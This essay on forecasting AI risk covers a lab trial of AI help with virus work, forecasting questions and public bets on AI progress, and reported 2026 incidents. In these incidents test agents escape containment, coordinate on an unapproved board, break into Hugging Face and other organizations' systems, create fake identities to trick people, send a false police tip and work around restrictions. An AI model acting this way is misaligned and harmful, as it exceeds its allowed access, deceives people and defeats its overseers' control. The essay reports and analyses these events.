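The survey's main purpose was to forecast a trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the language models of summer 2025, some of them without their usual biological safeguards. The forecasters predicted how many people in each group would complete all three tasks:

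| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about equal in size, those results mean that five people succeeded without AI and four with it. A trial this small could easily fail to detect a modest benefit, since even ten successes with AI against five without could be due to chance. But the result is evidence against the median forecast, which implied about 21 successes in the AI group.

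Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. Anyone judging by the test alone would have overestimated the danger from the models of mid-2025. The laboratory trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of estimates also narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the result, so it is hard to know which caused the narrowing.

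The forecasters' median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did. They didn't expect this soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. Forecasters have often underestimated the pace of AI, so this slow rise looks like the least reliable forecast in the survey.

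The experts in the 2025 study thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around the safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We don't know how concerned experts are*, objects that only 46 of about 1,500 invited experts finished the study, which they had been told would take five to 15 hours. Experts willing to spend that much time may be more worried about the subject than their colleagues.

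The epidemic forecast will be almost impossible to grade. If no such epidemic occurs in 2028, a forecaster who said 0.3% will score less than 0.02 bits better than one who said 1.5%. People can check only the test score and the laboratory trial in time.

### AI systems that break into computers

Early forecasters expected harm from AI agents too soon, at least by the standards of the people resolving the questions. In spring 2023, 43 people answered Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), a question about significant real-world harm done with a language model set up to pursue goals by itself. Their median forecast was May 2024, and they gave about a 4% chance to a date after 2026. In November 2025 the question was still unresolved.

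In December 2024, with three weeks to go, 29 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that an AI system would be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system before 2025 (*Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, 2024). The question resolved No. Forecasts were much higher when the deadline was 2033. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* stood at 88% in April 2025, and the Metaculus version was at 95% that November.

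Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) disagreed about when an AI would reach systems outside its designated environment. In July 2025, the median of 14 forecasters was July 2028, and they gave a one in four chance that this would happen before the end of January 2027. By November 2025, the median had moved to June 2029.

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity skills in an environment that was supposed to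 be sealed off.

In August METR published an independent investigation, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to early accounts, the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

The question about access before 2033 should now resolve Yes on its plain wording. The Manifold version describes an AI acting without human guidance. Nobody had told these agents to hack Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI had told them to solve hacking problems, and a strict reader could object that this counts as guidance. If the question resolves Yes, a forecaster who said 95% scores about 0.9 bits more on a logarithmic score than one who said 50%, but only about 0.1 bits more than the traders, who were at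 88%.

The timing is more surprising. The break-in came six months before the date by which forecasters had given it a one in four chance, and almost three years before their later median. It may not have been the first case, since Anthropic had already reported that its Mythos model escaped a test environment and reached the internet during safety testing (Fortune, 2026). There were only 14 forecasters, but they made the same kind of mistake as the much larger groups that forecast AI benchmarks.

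Other companies then checked their records. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, about one in 47,000 runs, a company would have a 50% chance of at least one incident after about 33,000 runs and a 95% chance after 141,006.

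The answer to a question about whether something will ever happen therefore depends heavily on how many times people run the models. But the independence assumption is doubtful here. In its September assessment, which by then covered four incidents, Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation while a configuration error connected them to the real internet. Fixing that error should make a repeat less likely. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

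In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case a Claude model sent a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders. Most people would probably count that as real-world AI misbehavior, but it would be hard to count under a forecasting question about unauthorized access.

All of these questions depend on what companies choose to reveal. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in Fortune (2026) that the public knows about the Hugging Face attack only because both companies disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic found its three cases only by going back through old runs, so a question that resolved No in an earlier year may have done so because nobody had looked. Questions about abilities have the same weakness. Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an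 "Autonomy level 1* concerns a danger threshold for AI that does machine learning research, and it resolves based on what Google reports about its own models. Traders gave an 80% chance that a Google system would reach the threshold before July 2030.

### Questions that the incidents left open

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) closed on July 1, 2026, two weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. Its 67 forecasters ended at a probability of 4%, and it resolved No. A Yes resolution required an attack that made substantial use of AI, was credibly attributed to a state, and disrupted critical infrastructure in one of 19 large countries.

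Some of these thresholds were low. A two-hour outage or losses of more than $1 million could count as disruption. But the question excluded spying that doesn't interrupt a service, and therefore one of the most serious cases known at the time. In November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign.

The Hugging Face attack would have failed too, even with a later deadline, because no state was behind it. Whether it disrupted critical infrastructure depends on whom one asks. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes it as exactly that. The RAND question lists sectors such as energy, water and hospitals, and a website for AI developers doesn't obviously belong to any of them. (An AI system wrote the OECD's explanation, and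 the OECD does not treat it as an official view.)

Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is another borderline case. The question has a deadline of 2045 and stood at about 60% in early 2026. It requires a deployed system and excludes laboratory demonstrations. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but it attacked Hugging Face from inside one of OpenAI's tests. The victim was a real company, so "demonstration" seems the wrong word, but the model wasn't working for a customer.

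Forecasters have also asked about theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and let anyone who has them run it without its developer. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights* resolves YES only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack before 2027 and says it believes the attackers took the weights of one of its own models. The price was around 54% at one point and 41% in mid-2026, when an automated trader's estimate was only 18%. Commenters on the market described a near miss in April, when someone gained unauthorized access to a preview of Mythos. Anthropic said the weights were not stolen, so the market stayed open.

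Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm* (2026) concerns whether the agents in the July attack took OpenAI's weights with them. In September, the forecast was 7%, from 14 people. Because the question requires confirmation before 2027, the forecast also reflects the chance that a theft would go unconfirmed.

### The two cruxes after July 2026

Two questions from the institute's studies of cruxes deal with behavior like this. One is the question about developers disabling a costly AI of their own after it has sought power. Manifold traders gave this a 66% chance by 2050 in May 2025. The criteria list seven kinds of behavior, any one of which is enough:

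| Behavior in the question | Closest event reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Taking a large amount of computing power | Agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, but it is unclear how much power they used |
| Opening or taking over a bank account or crypto wallet | No clear match |
| Trying to manipulate people into acting for it | An agent created fake identities to trick people into installing malicious code |
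| Infiltrating the controls of infrastructure or a factory | Claude reached companies' production systems, which are probably not controls in this sense |
| Acquiring or interfering with weapons | No clear match |
| Spreading itself or getting around limits on its activities | An OpenAI model escaped from its test environment |
| Hacking | OpenAI's agents and Claude broke into other organizations' systems |

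PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports the case of the fake identities. At least three of the seven kinds of behavior have therefore probably happened, which leaves the developers' response. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had paused an unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. (Fortune identifies this as one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, while KQED calls it another model.)

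If pausing a model counts as disabling it, the question should resolve Yes more than 23 years before its deadline, since the criteria don't require the measure to be permanent. But the headline is about an AI being "shut down", and a company pausing a test to improve its safeguards is more routine than that. Anthropic responded in October by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, which is a weaker case because the models kept running.

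If a paused test counted as shutting down a power-seeking AI, a Yes would probably change people's views less than they had expected. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* is about the chance that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The forecast was 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 and 13% if they didn't. Whoever chose 45% presumably had a more serious incident in mind than a paused test.

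Those prices are unreliable because only two people had traded and their forecasts contradict each other. The same page lists a 13% chance if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall chance can't be more than 13%. But the other pair of forecasts, combined with a 66% chance of a shutdown, implies about 34%.

The other crux is whether METR or a similar group will find by the end of 2030 that the best models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The July attack comes closest to meeting the second condition, acquiring resources. The agents obtained credentials and access that nobody had given them, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts resource acquisition among the warning signs in the case.

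There is much less evidence on the other two abilities. An AI whose weights remain on its developer's computers stops when the developer switches it off, however many outside systems it has entered. An agent trying to find out how a test is scored also has little reason to keep itself running after the test ends. A Yes would also require METR to reach a general conclusion about what the best models can do, which its account of one attack does not provide. The question therefore remains open, although the incidents should make a Yes look more likely than it did in 2023.

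Nate Soares, a prominent proponent, reads the attack similarly. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he treats internet access as the resource the agents grabbed and suggests that energy, computing power or trusting humans could come next. "We're not there yet", he says, but he thinks that is the trajectory. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* offers some support on abilities, finding that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were both far above the earlier trend in hacking skill. A skeptic can accept that finding and still doubt that such systems would try to escape anyone's control.

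A more concrete version of the METR crux will be settled sooner. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after its original instance is shut down. It also predicts that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model. The report will grade both predictions in 2027, but it gives no probabilities and allows partial credit. It graded last year's prediction of an emergency UN or NATO debate after an AI-driven attack as "partial" because the Security Council discussed AI risks in September, but no attack had clearly prompted the discussion.

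### What LEAP's experts expect

The LEAP panel answered questions about harm in its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, so its forecasts predate the July attack. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were less worried than experts about extinction, but on this question their median was higher.

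Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the 25% by each group's overall forecast gives a chance by 2031 of roughly 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

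For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert answered:

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The forecast risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Forecasters on both sides said this was because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

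Even the 10% is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave for 2100 in the 2022 tournament. The comparison is loose, because many of the tournament's experts came from the community that studies existential risk, while LEAP recruits more widely, but it gives some idea of how much forecasts depend on who counts as an expert. Another panel, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Its definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in damage, a million deaths or the collapse of democratic norms, a far lower threshold than the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

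The two LEAP thresholds for deaths, 50 people and a tenth of humanity, also differ by a factor of about 16 million. An accident that killed 60 people would resolve the smaller question as Yes, and a skeptic who sees AI as an ordinary dangerous technology, like cars or chemical plants, would have predicted it. Either threshold could be reached without anyone losing control of an AI.

Some of the panel's forecasts concern harms other than death. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The question resolves according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index.

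The forecasts that people can check earliest concern cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expected these totals:

| Reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, they would reach about $86 billion in 2031, more than the median expert expects even with rapid AI progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, but individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

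### A restriction that did not count

In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had already released both models, so the institute ruled that the directive did not meet the criterion.

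That ruling follows the wording, but the result is odd. Anyone asking whether a major government would step in against a powerful AI model had an answer within two days, but the question's resolution did not reflect it. The directive applied to most of the world's population, which is arguably a larger restriction than a delayed launch. The directive might also have raised a dispute about the phrase "on safety grounds", since governments use export controls for other purposes too.

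The strict wording did usefully separate limits on a model's release from limits on its use. Forecasters who expected an early restriction had pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model and to European regulatory powers that took effect in August. Those who expected a later one had argued that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology, and seldom its release. The June directive fits the second argument better, but a looser question would have resolved Yes and rewarded the forecasters who made the first. A companion question about any binding order limiting who may use a leading model would have recorded the intervention while keeping the two kinds of limit separate.

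## Bets between named people on AI progress and growth

Some people in the debate over AI have bet against each other under their own names. The best-known bets are about how quickly AI will improve and how it will affect the economy. Anyone can look up the terms, see who won and check whether the loser's views changed. By contrast, someone on a forecasting panel who misjudges AI usually loses very little, and few readers ever learn which panelist was wrong.

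### Seven milestones by 2026 or 2030

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that AI systems were three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who study trends in AI, thought this was strongly overstated and feared that it would push leaders of the effective altruism movement to act hastily. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones. They offered even odds for a deadline of January 1, 2026, and 3:1 odds in their favor for January 1, 2030.

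Barnett later went through the list and found fault with almost every item:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | The trend pointed above 90% within a few years, and guessing alone scores 25% |
| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | Computing power for training was doubling every six months, so another 3.5 years of that would be enough |
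| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Faulty code could pass the tests |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | Perhaps easier than Paul Christiano had suggested |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at near-human speed | Still a sound choice |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

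Two people took the bet. A forum member called Tomás B. took the 2026 version, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version and risked $1,500 to win $500.

Readers complained that these terms didn't match the claim Barnett and Besiroglu were attacking. To expect a profit, Helm-Burger had to be more than 75% sure that AI would reach at least two milestones by 2030, while the original post gave a probability of only a bit more than 30% for something much more drastic, so a person could believe the post and still sensibly refuse both bets. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of artificial general intelligence, so anyone who thought such intelligence might be close should expect AI to reach them easily. Others replied that an AI could become dangerous through its skill with software while still unable to stack plates.

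There was also the matter of money. Winning $500 on a stake of $1,500 after almost eight years is a return of a bit under 4% a year, and one reader pointed out that an index fund would probably do better. Several thought the winnings would be worth little if AI had upended the world by then. (Some suggested paying the worried side in advance, as the economist Bryan Caplan had done in his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky.)

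The terms were in fact riskier for Barnett and Besiroglu than they look. If each milestone has the same independent chance p of falling in time, then

P(at least two fall) = 1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶

If the seven milestones are independent and equally likely, the chance of reaching at least two passes 50% when each has only about a 23% chance. The two men could therefore have been right that each milestone would probably be missed by 2026 and still have been more likely than not to lose. The milestones weren't really independent, because one strong model could reach several, and that raises the threshold. Even so, when all seven milestones sound difficult, reaching at least two seems less likely than it is.

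Barnett's confidence fell quickly. When he accepted the bets, he already expected to lose the 2030 one but thought the odds made it worth taking. That summer, Google's Minerva model scored about 50% on MATH, and he cut his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He had also just read through the problems instead of relying on other people's descriptions and hand-picked examples, and found that many were simple. The previous record of 6.9%, which had made the benchmark look so hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. At this point he mainly concluded that MATH was easy, and he moved his timeline for artificial general intelligence by only a few years.

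By December, Barnett had revised his forecast for transformative AI as well as for the benchmark. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) put his median date at 2047 and the most likely single year at around 2035. He defined the date as the first year in which the world economy grows more than 30% above its previous peak, or something equally significant happens. He later said that his earlier median for a change on that scale had been around 2070.

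None of the reasons he listed was a milestone from the bet. He had thought that language models would struggle to reason reliably through many steps, and using ChatGPT convinced him otherwise. He attributed this change to his earlier ignorance of what such models could do, not to any new ability. A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037, and he decided to trust it over his intuition. He now expected regulation to cause a delay of three to ten years instead of 20, and he gave more weight to AI speeding up its own development and to companies spending $10 billion or more on training. He also noticed that almost everyone else was moving toward earlier dates.

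Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, almost three years before the first deadline. He didn't think he had technically lost yet, and doubted that even GPT-4, released two days before, had passed 80% on all 57 subjects in MMLU. But he expected to lose, and thought that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on December 23. Traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point gave the pair an 8% chance. The MATH and olympiad milestones had both been met by the end of 2025, so conceding was the right decision. Three years after the offer, the dishwashing robot and self-driving car milestones had still not been met.

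One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against, and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. He refused, because he saw a large gap between doing well on tests and changing how people live. He had made the same distinction in the comments on the original offer, well before he knew he would lose. His median for AI that could score very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his dates kept getting earlier. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* presents him as the voice for short timelines, with a median of 10 to 15 years until economic growth passes 5%, a much lower threshold than the 30% he used in 2022.

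### One bit from the mathematics olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether AI will improve smoothly or in sudden leaps. In late 2021 they looked for a question whose answer would favor one view over the other before it was too late to matter, which was surprisingly difficult. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on a long run of rapid growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly have won such a bet until shortly before the end of the world.

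They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which he later treated as exactly 16%. No money was involved, only credit for having been right:

if AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit

if it doesn't, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits

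Someone who had trusted the two equally should therefore now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A reader objected that this was far too strong, because each man had spent at most a few hours on the question and the result would partly reflect how well each had guessed. Christiano agreed that a smaller update would be reasonable.

He also announced in advance how a gold medal would change his mind, which hardly anyone else in these bets has done. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, would rise from 30% to 50%. To be consistent, each starting probability must equal the average of his probabilities after a medal and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Since he gave a medal an 8% chance, a failure should have lowered the first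 number from 25% to about 23.7% and the second from 30% to about 28.3%. His figures also imply that he gave a medal only about a 13% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040, and 6.4% if it wasn't.

Paul Christiano said that an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would reveal little about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky both liked similar methods for proving theorems. He said it also wouldn't test his belief that progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete, because few people had invested in AI for mathematics. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

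Early in 2025, Christiano explained in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* when he would concede. The AI had to exist before the 2025 contest, work within the 4.5 hours allowed each day, and fully solve enough problems without partial credit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. There was some confusion about whether an AI that solved the problems later in 2025 should count, and he said he would have given 10% to a version of the bet that allowed this. A win for Yudkowsky on that version would have counted for only about 0.7 bits, so a few months' difference in the wording could have reduced his credit by almost a third.

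In 2021, Christiano first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate a lot after looking at real problems and medal cutoffs. He later thought his final estimate had still been so low partly because he had overestimated the difficulty of something he knew well, as people often do, and because he wanted to stay consistent. But he didn't think these were the main reasons, since public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

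In July Google and OpenAI each announced a language model that had solved the first five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), prediction market prices had implied that gold was unlikely that year. The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medalists grade its proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons with human contestants when companies choose their own test conditions and disclose them later, if at all. Christiano confirmed that the medal counted, and the Manifold market resolved YES.

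A separate forecast of his turned out better. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads, which he defined by a rule that usually picked problem 6. Neither model solved problem 6 in 2025. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for this question, so the result can't be used to compare the two forecasters.

The medal may have been partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) cites difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The models solved the five problems he rated between 5 and 25 and missed the one he rated 50, which he calls "brutal". An olympiad normally has two hard problems, and only one other since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. In a more typical year the same models might have solved four, although the gold threshold might also have been lower.

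Epoch AI argues that the models showed no new ability. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad by May 2025, and a specialized Google system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI had warned before the contest, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), that the baseline was high. The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI, because each model could submit only one answer per problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved.

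This is a good argument about what someone following AI closely could learn in July 2025, but it weakens the bet less. Christiano gave his 8% in February 2022, so the later progress that Epoch AI treats as already known, including the results from 2024 and May 2025, was part of the surprise. The uneven problems are a better reason to discount the bit, since they helped decide whether the same level of skill earned gold or silver.

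It is hard to tell whether Christiano's forecasts moved as much as he had promised, because so much else has happened since. In November 2026 he warned of a possible takeover within a year, which goes far beyond the promised shift from 25% to 40% by 2040. But he was responding to METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, and the school mathematics contest presumably had little influence on his warning.

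### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on a broader test on December 30, 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks taken from Marcus's earlier writing. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

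Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even at those stakes (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus could accept them while privately giving AI a 90% chance, so the two added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They have also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs than if he stood to lose $20,000 outright.

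A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. A task counts if the judges find that it was feasible at a modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, even if nobody has performed it. They can allow some tailoring, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. The bettors left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on robots.

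The last column here is a rough reading of how things stood in late 2026. The judges may well be stricter, especially about reliability.

| Task | Human standard | Done by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, get the jokes and summarize it without spoilers | Ordinary adult | Probably |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | Probably |
| Write obituaries and short biographies fit for the *New York Times*, with nothing made up | Ordinary adult | Probably |
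| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Probably |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | The very best | No clear case |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | The very best | No clear case |
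| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries | The very best | Arguable |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | The very best | Probably |

That makes five tasks, with three more in doubt. (These are the ten tasks in Marcus's correct forecast for the end of 2025.)

If AI manages everything in the table except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, Brundage has seven tasks and needs one more. Each of those three has to be done with little or no human involvement. Discovery looks the most promising, now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, but the judges would have to accept mathematics as science and decide how much the people working with the system had contributed.

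The evidence on fiction is less encouraging for him. In her August scoring, also posted as *Hurtling through 2026*, Ajeya Cotra judged that AI had not managed to make a story game as good as her favorites. That is a lower bar than a Pulitzer, though the tasks differ somewhat.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made the proof task easier after an expert raised concerns. The AI must formalize the proofs in 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, but the papers' definitions and theorems must already exist in formal libraries or need only a limited amount of extra reading. Forecasters did not see this task as the main obstacle to Brundage winning. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him a 17% chance in January 2025, although a companion forecast put the proof task at 90% by 2030.

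If Brundage loses, a forecaster who gave him a 17% chance of winning will score about 3.2 bits better than one who gave him 91%, his break-even point. Most of that difference would be a penalty for the second forecaster's overconfidence. Brundage would lose the whole bet even if AI managed seven of the ten tasks, far more than most people expected in 2024.

### A boom in American incomes by 2033

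In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll negotiated a bet on economic growth in public, on the social network X, in about two days. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill in betting on a boom, and Andrew Ho joined Moll in betting against one. The terms, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), consist of three separate bets:

| Betting on a boom | Stake | Betting against | Stake |
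|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person after inflation is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. At a more usual growth rate of 2% a year, a 15% rise takes about seven years.

The clause about the peak protects Moll's side from a rebound. If output per head fell by 14% in a slump and then recovered fully within a year, it would have grown by 16%, but Americans would be no richer than before the slump. A second clause protects MacAskill's side by counting only humans in the population. If statisticians counted AI systems as people, output per head could collapse during the kind of boom MacAskill has in mind.

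If a government release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the third official estimate. Later revisions won't reopen a settled bet. A boom would settle the bet at once, but Moll and Ho can't win until early 2034. All payments rise with consumer prices. Nobody has put money into escrow, so everyone can keep their stake invested, but each side has to trust the other to pay.

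At 4:1 odds the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This is also what the document calls the implied probability of a boom, but it assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the winner in a boom as in an ordinary year. Adjusting for inflation doesn't fix that, because the trouble is how rich the winner would already be. Write p for the chance of a boom and v for the value of an extra dollar in a boom relative to its value otherwise. MacAskill's side risks one dollar to win four, so the bet is worth taking if

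p × 4v > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(1 + 4v)

| Value of a boom dollar (v) | Break-even chance of a boom |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |

If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to wealth, the distortion is small for someone who would be only 15% richer in a boom, with a v of 0.87 and a break-even probability of 22%. It is large for someone who owns shares in AI companies and expects them to quadruple. That person should refuse the bet unless they think a boom is at least 50% likely. The same effect benefits Moll and Ho, who would pay out when money mattered less to them. If a boom would halve the value of a dollar to Ho, he could put its probability at 30% and still like his side of the bet.

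A dollar can also be more valuable in a boom, for example to someone who lives on wages and expects AI to push them down while the economy soars. Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, and the most important part of that work might be over by the time output per head has jumped by 15%. The five men may also care more about making a public point than about the money. So the bet doesn't show that they agreed on 20%, or even that 20% lies between their real estimates.

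The odds are still striking, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2% or 3% chance to growth above 15% in the world economy in any year before 2100. The US could boom without the rest of the world, which makes the bet easier to win, but the boom has to happen 67 years sooner.

### Faster AI and more dangerous AI

The two settled bets were about how fast AI would progress, and the people who expected slower progress lost both. Most of the forecasters Todd scored also expected progress to be slower than it was. Two bets are a small sample, though, and Barnett and Besiroglu chose their own milestones badly. Marcus, Moll and Ho may still win their bets.

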